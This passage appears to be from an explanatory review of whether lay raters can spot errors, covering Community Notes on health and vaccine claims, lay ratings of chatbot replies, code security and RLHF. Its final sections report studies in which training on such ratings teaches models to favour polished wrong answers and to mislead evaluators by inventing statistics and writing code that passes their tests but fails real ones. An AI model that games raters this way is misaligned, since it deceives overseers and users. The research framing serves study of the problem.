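Before settling their differences, the reviewers agreed on accuracy for 96% of the notes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every note gets the top grade, and two people assigning the three grades at random in the proportions above would agree on 95%. The reviewers' 87% agreement on source credibility is stronger evidence, since random grading would produce only about 44%.

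Many of these notes probably took little medical knowledge to judge. More than a third dealt with conspiracy theories, and Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said that notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation." The error in the lithium post is far from obvious, so notes on posts like it may be less accurate.

### Accurate, or faithful to the source?

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable result in *Beyond the Crowd*. They collected 30,791 English health notes from X, of which 3,713 had a verdict from raters. From these they built the HealthNotes dataset, with 634 notes that raters had found helpful and 634 they had found unhelpful.

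The AI model GPT-4.1 then checked whether at least one of each note's sources helped readers assess the post. If so, it checked whether the note distorted any of its sources. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Raters found the note helpful | Raters found the note unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | 566 of 634 (89%) | 453 of 634 (71%) |
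| Relevant evidence and no distortion ("correct") | 477 of 634 (75%) | 281 of 634 (44%) |

Raters favored correct notes to some extent, but a quarter of the notes they found helpful failed one of the two checks. The JAMA reviewers found fault with only one note in 40, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Much of the difference between the JAMA and GPT-4.1 results probably comes from their standards. The JAMA reviewers judged whether a note was accurate, while GPT-4.1 checked whether it matched its sources. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note that linked to a general page on heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. GPT-4.1 fairly marked the evidence as irrelevant, but a note can cite an irrelevant page and still be right that no such warning exists. Conversely, a note that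 faithfully repeats a bad source would pass GPT-4.1's check. The JAMA reviewers graded sources for credibility, but a highly credible source may not support the note that cites it.

GPT-4.1 was also given only part of each source. Software split every linked page into passages of a few hundred words and kept the one most similar to the post. If the volunteer had relied on a different part of the page, GPT-4.1 could wrongly flag the note as distorting its source. A note with several links failed if GPT-4.1 judged that it distorted any one of the passages.

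AI models did much better when they wrote notes from these same passages. GPT-4.1 wrote correct notes 88% of the time when given the volunteers' sources for the 634 helpful notes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, so GPT-4.1 wasn't simply rating its own notes higher. The models may well be more careful than volunteers, but they also had an advantage because they wrote from the exact passages that GPT-4.1 would check, while volunteers could use the whole page.

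Three graduate students reviewed 100 of GPT-4.1's correctness judgments, and the majority accepted 97 of them. This suggests that the model read the passages well, but it doesn't show whether they were the right passages, because the students saw the same excerpts, along with the model's reasoning.

The two samples also differ in subject and period. The JAMA notes were all about COVID-19 vaccines and came from a single year. HealthNotes runs from May 2022 to August 2025 and includes treatments, diets, supplements and health policy. By 2023, fact-checkers and health agencies had already answered many false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, so volunteers could easily find a suitable source. They may find no such answer to a claim about an obscure supplement.

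A physician's review of the 157 helpful notes that failed GPT-4.1's checks would show how many were medically wrong. If the JAMA figure applied to them too, nearly all would be accurate but poorly supported. Poor support would still be a weakness, because a reader who follows the link can't confirm the correction.

### Do raters reward fluent writing?

Wu and colleagues argue that raters often reward fluent style over factual rigor. They base this mainly on the 89 helpful notes that cited relevant evidence but failed the correctness check. Two experts reviewed these notes and found that some made unsupported claims, some misread their sources, and others drew conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

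In their review, Wu and colleagues explain what was wrong with the notes but not why raters approved them. They didn't measure how fluent the notes were or compare them with clumsier notes that made the same points. Raters may not have opened the links, or may have misunderstood what they read there. They may also have known that the post was false and approved a note that said so, without caring much about its sources.

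One volunteer answered a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused a spike in cancer with a note saying that cancer rates had declined since the pandemic began. The study cited in the note had found a 7.3% drop in cancer diagnoses. That doesn't mean there was less cancer, since many people put off seeing a doctor during the pandemic. A rater who didn't know this could open the link, see the decline and approve the note in good faith.

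Results from HealthJudge, another AI model in the study, provide some indirect support for the claim about style. Wu and colleagues trained it on raters' verdicts and gave it only the post and the note's text, without the links. On 1,000 notes outside its training data, it matched raters' verdicts about 81% of the time, averaged over helpful and unhelpful notes. So a note's text predicts fairly well whether raters will find it helpful. But HealthJudge may have been responding to the note's argument rather than its style, since the text contains both.

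A more direct test would be to write a polished and a clumsy version of each note, with the same facts and links, and show each version to different raters. If the polished versions got better ratings even when their sources didn't support them, Wu and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Note writers don't need medical training if they can find someone else's answer. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein, Warren and colleagues examined how often note writers use the work of professional fact-checkers. They sorted the links in 664,000 English notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, leaving out notes that defended a post or dealt with advertising and spam.

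At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. An earlier study found that only 1.2% of links went to fact-checkers, possibly because it used a shorter list of organizations and counted newspapers' fact-checking sections as news.

Notes on health, science and scams cited fact-checks more often than notes on technology or sports. So did notes on posts that repeated a conspiracy theory or were part of a broader misleading narrative. Borenstein and colleagues had an AI model classify about 8,000 published notes, half with a link to a fact-check and half without. It connected 44% of the notes that had fact-check links with such narratives, compared with 22% of those that didn't. If 7% of all published notes cite a fact-checker, about 13% of those on broader narratives do.

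Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, extended the question to 79 languages, using 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. Only 3.2% of the notes cited a fact-checking organization certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. X published 12.7% of the notes that did and 8.1% of the rest.

The advantage varied a lot by language:

| Language | Share of notes citing a certified fact-checker | X published, if they cited one | X published, all notes |
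|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 25.2% | 11.6% |
| Turkish | 2.1% | 26.0% | 16.5% |
| Italian | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.0% |

Italian notes cited fact-checkers most often, but the citations didn't help. More than three quarters of the Italian notes that cited a fact-checker linked to one working mainly in another language, which might have put raters off. But more than half of the Japanese notes that cited a fact-checker also linked to one working mainly in another language, and they still did well. Twenty-four languages have only one certified fact-checking organization. Stewart and colleagues didn't separate medical notes from others, so these figures can't show whether medical notes depend on fact-checkers more in some languages.

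Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on fact-checkers, while Stewart and colleagues call the reliance minimal, even though their numbers are broadly similar. Counting links to fact-checks can understate this reliance, because a volunteer can learn from a fact-check that a study doesn't say what a post claims, then cite only the study. Links could also overstate how much fact-checks help, because notes with fact-checks may do better partly because fact-checkers choose prominent claims that they can clearly refute. Raters are also divided about fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes citing them got more praise for good sources and also more complaints about missing or unreliable ones.

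Notes on medical claims clearly rely on professionals of some kind. Nearly all the vaccine notes in the JAMA sample cited at least moderately credible sources, such as research papers, news reports or fact-checks. Some note writers may be doctors or pharmacists who already know the answer, but readers can't tell that from the links.

This arrangement depends on someone still producing the sources. Stewart and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of fact-checking organizations expected to reduce their output as Meta ended its funding, and 8% thought they might close. Meta's Oversight Board doesn't consider notes an adequate replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times. Losing fact-checkers might matter little for the lithium post, because a note could cite the drug's leaflet. It would matter more for a new claim that no agency or researcher had addressed, because volunteers,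 unlike fact-checkers, usually can't call a specialist.

### Which vaccine claims get a note

Health notes go without a verdict about as often as notes in general. In the data that Wu and colleagues collected, 87.9% of health notes never got enough ratings for one. Stewart and colleagues found almost the same figure, 88.1%, for English notes on all subjects. X published about 9.6% of the health notes and 7.8% of the English notes overall. The two datasets cover different periods, but raters don't seem to avoid medicine.

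Crowd note contributors may avoid particular medical claims. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, all of which volunteers had called misleading in at least one proposed note. X had published a note on only 155 of them (6.9%).

The researchers recruited 382 American adults online and showed each 15 posts without notes. Two participants rated each post from 1 to 5 for how believable the claim was and how difficult it would be to fact-check. X had published notes on 9.3% of the posts that participants rated easiest to check, compared with 5.0% of those they rated hardest. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, reposts and follower count.

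Plausible claims did worse too. The table gives the share of participants' ratings that were for posts with a published note.

| Believability | Easy to check (1) | Hard to check (3–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| High (3–5) | 8.3% | 4.6% |

Based on their average ratings, 496 posts were both plausible and hard to check. X had published notes on 4.6% of them, or about 23 posts, compared with 10.5% of easily checked posts. The difficulty of checking accounted for about half of the relationship between plausibility and missing notes.

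This pattern matters because people are more likely to believe a plausible falsehood than an obvious one. As an illustration, Wack and colleagues calculate that removing the disadvantage of hard claims would have prevented about 58,000 reposts in their sample. Professional fact-checking has a similar bias. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* reports that there are too few fact-checkers to check every claim, so they have to favor obviously false content over more complex material.

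Volunteers wrote as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but the notes on hard claims got fewer ratings. The best-rated note on a post had 69 ratings on average. Each additional point of difficulty was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings, including 5.1 fewer "helpful" ratings. The drop in "unhelpful" ratings was 1.3 and wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis.

Difficulty made no difference to how many notes volunteers wrote once someone had written the first, but the sample includes only posts with at least one proposed note. It leaves out posts that nobody recognized as misleading, which would probably have included the lithium post.

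### Unwilling or unable to judge?

Wack and colleagues attribute the missing ratings to laziness. In their view, raters avoid claims that take effort to evaluate, and the program doesn't reward them for the extra work. Another possible explanation is that raters can't tell whether the notes are right. Suppose a note cites a study of vaccine side effects in young men, and a rater reads it carefully but can't work out whether the comparison group was suitable. Leaving the note unrated would be the responsible choice, but it would look the same in the data as not bothering to read it.

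The survey can't separate these explanations because participants said how difficult a claim would be to check, and "difficult" could mean either tedious or beyond their ability. Checking a claim about the number of deaths in a public database might take an hour of searching but no training, whereas someone might look up a claim about how a vaccine affects the immune system in five minutes and still need years of study to assess it.

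Participants also disagreed widely about difficulty, with a correlation of only 0.075 between two ratings of the same post. Even the average of two ratings would mostly reflect who happened to rate the post. Wack and colleagues reply that random noise tends to weaken a measured relationship, so the true effect is probably larger than their estimate. The effect also persisted when they compared posts rated by the same participant, so a few unusual participants are unlikely to have produced it.

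Laypeople's difficulty ratings are noisy, and they also depend only on what the raters notice in a post. Someone might rate the lithium tips as easy to check, for example, so the "easy" group could include some of the claims that need the most specialized knowledge. The survey would then be a poor guide to specialized harms, even if it accurately measures which claims look hard to check.

Wack and colleagues also tested another explanation, that raters were right to hold back because the hard claims were true. They used GPT-4.1 and, for uncertain cases, GPT-5 to check the posts with web search. The models labeled 72.4% of the posts false and 16.9% true, and they weren't significantly more likely to label the harder ones true. So restraint about true claims probably doesn't explain the pattern.

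The AI check took an average of 77 seconds for the hardest third of posts and 66 seconds for the easiest third, which supports the idea that hard claims take more effort. But the models were also slightly less confident about the hard claims, as one would expect if the evidence were harder to interpret, so both explanations remain possible.

The reasons raters gave for their ratings are a little more informative. On harder claims, they complained more often that a note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect, biased or badly sourced. If many people had misunderstood the medicine and voted anyway, we might expect more complaints that the notes were wrong. The result fits better with people skipping notes because they were lazy or unsure. The notes on hard claims may also have been weaker, since they had slightly fewer links.

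Nonpublication could have caused some of the drop in ratings, rather than the reverse, because more people see and can rate a note once X publishes it. But this would explain the whole drop only if published notes got several hundred more ratings than unpublished ones, so it probably explains only part. Published notes on hard claims also appeared no later than other notes, which is slightly puzzling because a note that gathers ratings slowly should take longer to qualify. With only 155 posts, the study could easily have missed a delay.

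An experiment could pay some raters extra to evaluate hard notes, give others the relevant medical facts, and see which group's ratings improved more. Researchers could also check whether doctors and pharmacists skip the same medical notes as other raters.

The answer would affect what X should do. Wack and colleagues suggest giving raters more credit for working on difficult claims. This could work well against laziness, but it would also give raters who can't judge a note a reason to guess. Votes like that buried the pharmacist's note in the lithium example. They also propose alerting raters with expertise in the subject, which would help under either explanation.

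Even among posts whose claims looked easiest to check, more than 90% had no published note, so the difficulty of checking claims doesn't account for most of the missing notes. The best-rated notes averaged 37 "helpful" ratings and 30 "unhelpful" ones, so raters often disagreed. Vaccines are politically charged, and some raters may have rejected notes because they distrusted health agencies.

### Simple facts that went without notes

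Disagreement alone can keep a simple correction from appearing. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automatic results feed. The feed updated one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

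DiResta examined 60 proposed notes, none of which X published, on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results. The Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had also called the claim false.

It took some care to see what had happened, and X's AI tool for drafting notes initially missed the delay and confirmed that the screenshot matched the published results. But once a note explained the delay, raters could check the vote totals without special training. There was also no shortage of ratings, since an independent analysis classified nearly all the notes as lacking consensus. DiResta blames partisan disagreement, which seems likely, although she doesn't report how each political camp voted. Organized voting against the notes could have produced a similar result.

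Partisan disagreement probably also explains most of the missing notes in NewsGuard's midterm count, where only 13 of the posts with false claims had one. The Straits Times reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, spread at least four of the false claims and that none of those posts had a note.

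## Can lay raters see what is wrong with an AI system's answer?

Partisan voting is less of a problem when people rate a chatbot's answer to a personal question. But laypeople can miss what is wrong with the answer, even when they know what to look for.

### Comfort and agreement

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a friend hasn't answered her messages for a week and must be tired of her. The chatbot could comfort her by saying that the silence must hurt. It could suggest another explanation, perhaps that the friend is busy. Or it could agree that the friend has clearly lost interest, although it has no way of knowing. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these behaviors soothing, reframing and endorsing. One reply can do all three, and an endorsing reply can sound as kind as any other.

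Their rubric divides each behavior into three parts. For endorsing, the rater checks whether the reply states someone's motives or a future outcome as fact, whether it agrees with the user about who is to blame, and whether it makes the conversation more emotional. The rater records whether each part is present and, if it is, scores its strength from 1 to 4.

The AI model GPT-5.6 Luna answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model endorsed more and reframed less than it did without instructions, and as a therapist it did the opposite. It stated unproven motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

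Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to each read one post and its three replies and fill in a lay version of the rubric. This gave about three lay ratings for each of 90 replies. Two people from a professional counseling program independently scored 60 of the replies, and the researchers compared the lay majority's judgments with those on which both people agreed. The agreement figures in the table are a form of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

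| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority's sensitivity | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay majority's specificity | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement between the two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average against trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Each AI judge against trained average | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.65 |

The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both trained raters had marked. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but laypeople may have been no worse at recognizing endorsing than soothing, since sensitivity and specificity add up to about 146% for each of the three behaviors. The lay raters were more willing to mark a reply as soothing, so they caught more real cases but also raised more false alarms. They may therefore have missed some endorsing because they were cautious about marking it, and clearer instructions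 might reduce those misses.

More raters might also help. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsing (reliability was 0.08, where 1 is perfect), so many of their errors could be random. If the errors were independent, each rater would have caught about 57% of the instances, and a majority of 101 such raters would catch about 91%. But a larger crowd would still miss any endorsing replies that look fine to nearly everyone. Three ratings per reply are too few to tell whether the errors are independent, and with only 30 instances, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

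The two trained raters often disagreed with each other about what counted as endorsing. The comparison used only the instances that both of them marked, which should be the clearer cases, so the lay majority's misses are more surprising.

Lay raters found the replies about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the model without instructions. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would not learn that the friend endorses more, and training on those ratings would do little to make a model endorse less.

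Endorsing isn't always harmful, since someone who has been treated badly may need to hear that they are right. Chi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to users afterwards, so their study shows that laypeople can miss a behavior, but not how much harm they miss.

### Medical answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three AI models to each of the 30 medical questions. The table gives the average scores, out of 5.

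| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) | Actionability (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

Laypeople rated the models in the same order on trust as physicians did on accuracy, though with much smaller gaps. Their ratings of actionability (whether an answer gave clear steps to take) separated the models about as well as the physicians' ratings did. On ease of understanding, they rated the models in the reverse order. Physicians also found ChatGPT's answers the most complete, and complete answers may be harder to read but easier to act on. The model that a lay panel prefers can therefore depend on what the panel is asked to rate.

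These averages don't show whether laypeople can pick out a single model's bad answers. The correlation between lay trust and physician-rated accuracy was 0.03 for ChatGPT's answers, 0.12 for Claude's and 0.47 for Gemini's. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand (a correlation of −0.37). They trusted answers slightly less when physicians saw more potential for harm, but none of those correlations was statistically significant.

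Noise in the ratings limits how high these correlations could go. Each group's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5, so even if the two groups' underlying opinions matched perfectly, the correlation would be only about

$$\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.50} \approx 0.49$$

By that standard, laypeople did about as well as possible on Gemini's answers and poorly on the other two models'. With 30 answers per model, though, chance could explain much of the difference. Physicians also rated most of the answers fairly safe, so the study is a weak test of whether laypeople would notice a dangerous one.

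In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately included poor answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients' questions, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low, then selected 30 of each and 30 answers by doctors. About 100 people took part in each of three experiments.

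In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and were as confident when wrong as when right. In another, participants rated answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow the advice. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors', so they may have noticed some of the difference in accuracy.

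The "low accuracy" label is broad enough to include an answer that one physician said yes to and three said maybe to, even though none had called it wrong. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison, since they were quick forum replies, and one about taping fingers had several typos. But these weaknesses don't fully explain why people were willing to follow advice that most of the physicians had doubts about. Length doesn't explain it either, because the low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47.

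Current models probably give fewer inaccurate answers than the one in this study, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier for patients to recognize.

### Style and public votes

Experts and lay raters can like the same things about an answer. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists answer the public, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters, 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists, weren't told that AI had written any of the answers. Both groups rated the AI answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and the therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

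The AI answers were much longer than the therapists'. The published effect size implies that a random ChatGPT answer would be longer than a random therapist's answer about 98% of the time. The therapists' answers scored better on a standard readability formula, but raters found the AI answers clearer. Among users who had never had therapy, Gemini had a smaller lead over the therapists than ChatGPT did, while Llama's lead was similar to ChatGPT's. Gemini's answers were also closer in length to the therapists'. This pattern fits a preference among raters for longer answers, but the models differ in other ways too. A better test would vary the length while keeping the advice the same.

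Wang and colleagues checked beforehand that none of the answers contained harmful content. Their results therefore show what people like in answers when none of them is harmful, and laypeople and therapists largely agreed on that. High ratings didn't mean that people trusted AI in general, since about three quarters of the users would still rather get help from a human therapist.

The same preferences can influence public voting leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A leaderboard can turn these votes into a score *s* for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. To account for style, it can add a term for the difference *x* in, say, length between the two answers:

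$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

Here *β* measures how strongly voters favor longer answers. The site can estimate *β* from the votes and then rank the models by *s* alone.

Suppose models A and B answer medical questions. B writes longer, warmer answers, and voters prefer them 55% of the time when neither model makes a serious mistake. But one in ten of B's answers contains a dangerous error that only trained people notice. Trained people make up 2% of public voters, and they always vote against those answers.

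| Who votes | B's share of votes | B's share without the style effect |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 54.9% | 49.9% |
| Trained people only | 49.5% | 45.0% |

The dangerous errors barely affect B's share of the public vote. Correcting for style makes the two models look equally good, because it removes B's unfair advantage but voters still don't know about the errors. The correction can also remove an advantage that an answer deserves, since an answer may be longer because it includes a warning about drug interactions.

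If the site counts only trained voters, A leads narrowly, and its lead grows once the site also corrects for style. B loses one vote for each dangerous answer, the same as it might for a clumsy sentence. If only one in a hundred of B's answers were dangerous, B would win about 54% of the trained vote and rank first. To catch rare but serious errors, a site would have to ask experts to report them separately, because a vote for the better answer doesn't record how bad the other one was.

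Trained voters would also need to vote on questions in their own field. A pharmacist comparing two answers about tax law is a lay rater, but a leaderboard open to anyone with a professional degree would count the vote as an expert's.

### Code that works but isn't safe

Users who test software by running it mostly learn whether it does what they asked. Suppose a chatbot writes a login page that stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easy to crack. The site's owner can log in without trouble and has no reason to suspect a problem.

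*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 162 people who do "vibe coding", which means describing software in everyday language and judging the result mainly by running it. Non-coders, novices and professional developers were all broadly aware that AI-written code can be risky, but their ability to evaluate and debug it depended on experience. A general warning about risky code would therefore add little to what non-coders already know, and it wouldn't help them find a flaw in a login page, for example.

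Vibe coding also seems to produce more flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026) used an automated scanner to compare real software projects before and after each change. Vibe-coded changes added 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes people wrote alone and 0.15 for changes people and AI wrote together. People may vibe-code different kinds of projects, which could explain part of the gap. The figures also don't show whether users read the code and missed the flaws or didn't read it at all.

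Even people with the relevant knowledge don't always use it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and watched them complete coding tasks with an AI assistant. No one's first prompt mentioned security, even when the developer had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. Developers who had started their careers before AI coding tools appeared didn't handle security reliably better or worse than those who started after.

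Bappy and colleagues argue that the main cause, more than ignorance or carelessness, is that AI coding tools encourage developers to focus on getting a feature to work and leave security for later review. Some developers habitually asked the AI, once the code worked, whether any security concerns remained. The study had only 15 participants, so it can't show how common any of this is. But it suggests that a company that hires security experts to rate AI-written code should ask them specifically about security, since a general question about quality may not prompt them to use their expertise.

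In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), developers without security experience who used Google's Gemini scored slightly higher on security than similar developers who worked without AI. But one participant who trusted Gemini's code admitted to not knowing enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. An AI system may well write safer code than a beginner would, while the beginner still can't tell when it has made a mistake.

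### What only the user can report

Users also know things that no outside rater does, such as what they meant to ask and whether they could follow the instructions. The lay raters in *What Users Cannot See* judged replies to strangers' posts, and only the person who wrote the post could have said whether a reply was comforting.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied the complaints people make during ordinary chats, for example when they correct a chatbot or rephrase a question it misunderstood. In 1,000 such cases, they had AI models revise the original answer once without the complaint and once with it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed it 26% of the time without the complaint and 53% with it.

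A stronger AI model then compared the two revisions. In cases where only the revision based on the user's complaint had fixed the problem, the model preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Otherwise, it called a tie or chose the revision that still had the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users are supplying information the models don't have.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because an AI model also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its decisions on real chats agreed poorly with a human annotator's (kappa = 0.24). It also checked whether the revision did what the user wanted, not whether the user was right. If a user wrongly insisted that ibuprofen is safe with lithium and the chatbot gave in, the revision could count as a success.

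A more controlled experiment avoided this problem by putting known errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. An AI model introduced the errors, for example by removing a crucial detail or swapping a cause with its effect, then wrote feedback as if from a user. Gemini fixed 86% of the errors without feedback, about 90% when the feedback said only that something was wrong, and 96% when it explained the correction. The AI judge again had trouble, choosing the corrected answer in only 55% of cases where Gemini had needed feedback to fix the error. Human annotators agreed well with the scoring here (a kappa of 0.81), so this is stronger evidence that AI judges can miss a real improvement.

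All the feedback in this experiment was correct, so the result shows how useful a complaint is once someone has noticed the error. Most users wouldn't notice a specialized harm, so they wouldn't complain about it. The study also compared users only with AI judges, so it can't show that users notice things human experts miss.

The researchers left out complaints that applied only to the person making them, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Their filter classed about half of the complaints as irrelevant to other users. But outside experts are least likely to guess these personal needs, so the study probably leaves out much of what only users can report.

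Sometimes the user and the expert each have only part of the information. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a headache without mentioning that she takes lithium, and it recommends ibuprofen. A pharmacist who reads the exchange sees ordinary advice. The woman may rate the answer as helpful because she doesn't know that the two drugs interact. The pharmacist would have to ask about her other medicines to find the problem.

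## What happens when an AI system is trained on ratings from people who cannot check it?

Developers train models on ratings from people who cannot check the answers. If many raters approve of an answer because they can't see the error in it, training makes the model more likely to give similar answers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and collects many preference comparisons between its answers. The developer then uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answers raters will like. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced so that it produces a score instead of text.

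Each answer gets its own score, called its reward (*R*). The rewards follow the same Bradley–Terry formula as the leaderboard in the earlier example, without the term for style. The developer fits the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, since adding ten points to every reward would not change any prediction.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this training can produce answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

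$$\text{average reward} - \tau \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, and *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this problem, which multiplies each answer's old probability by *e*<sup>R/τ</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Real training only approximates this solution, but the exact one shows what the method is meant to produce.

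### A wrong answer that raters prefer

Suppose a model can answer a medical question with a correct but plain answer or a wrong but polished one. Lay raters choose the wrong answer with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a reward about one point higher. If a tenth of the raters are experts who always choose the correct answer, the wrong one still wins

$$0.9 \times 0.73 \approx 66\%$$

of comparisons. The experts shrink its lead to about 0.65 points, but training still favors it. Experts would have to make up about 32% of the raters to reverse the result.

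Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people doesn't help. With 100 comparisons, the developer can estimate that the wrong answer wins between 56% and 75% of the time, and with 10,000, between 65% and 67%. The estimate becomes more precise, but the raters still prefer the wrong answer. If the developer instead asks five people about each comparison and keeps only the majority's choice, the wrong answer wins about 78% of the time, and its lead in reward nearly doubles.

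Most models also make some errors that anyone can see. Suppose the model starts out giving the correct answer 80% of the time, the polished wrong answer 10% and an obviously wrong answer 10%. The last column shows the exact solution when *τ* is 1.

| Answer | Before training | Wins against the correct answer | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 80% | | 80.6% |
| Wrong, polished | 10% | 66% | 19.3% |
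| Wrong, obvious | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The overall error rate falls only from 20% to 19.4%, but nearly all of the remaining errors are ones that most raters prefer to the truth. A developer who relied on those raters would think the model had improved a lot. With a penalty one fifth as strong, the model would give the polished wrong answer 76% of the time.

Training can do much less damage if the model rarely makes the error before training. If it gave the polished wrong answer once in a thousand times, the same training with *τ* at 1 would raise that only to about twice in a thousand.

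### An early test with evaluators short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

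For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on earlier human judgments of such arguments and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
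|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that sometimes passed all the students' tests while failing most of the real ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

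Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Anyone could have checked the reading answers with enough time, but the passages averaged nearly 4,000 words. The study is therefore about people who have the necessary training but can't check an answer in the time available. A similar effect should occur when people lack the knowledge to check an answer, because the training algorithm receives only their verdicts, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

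### How much of the result was due to the setup?

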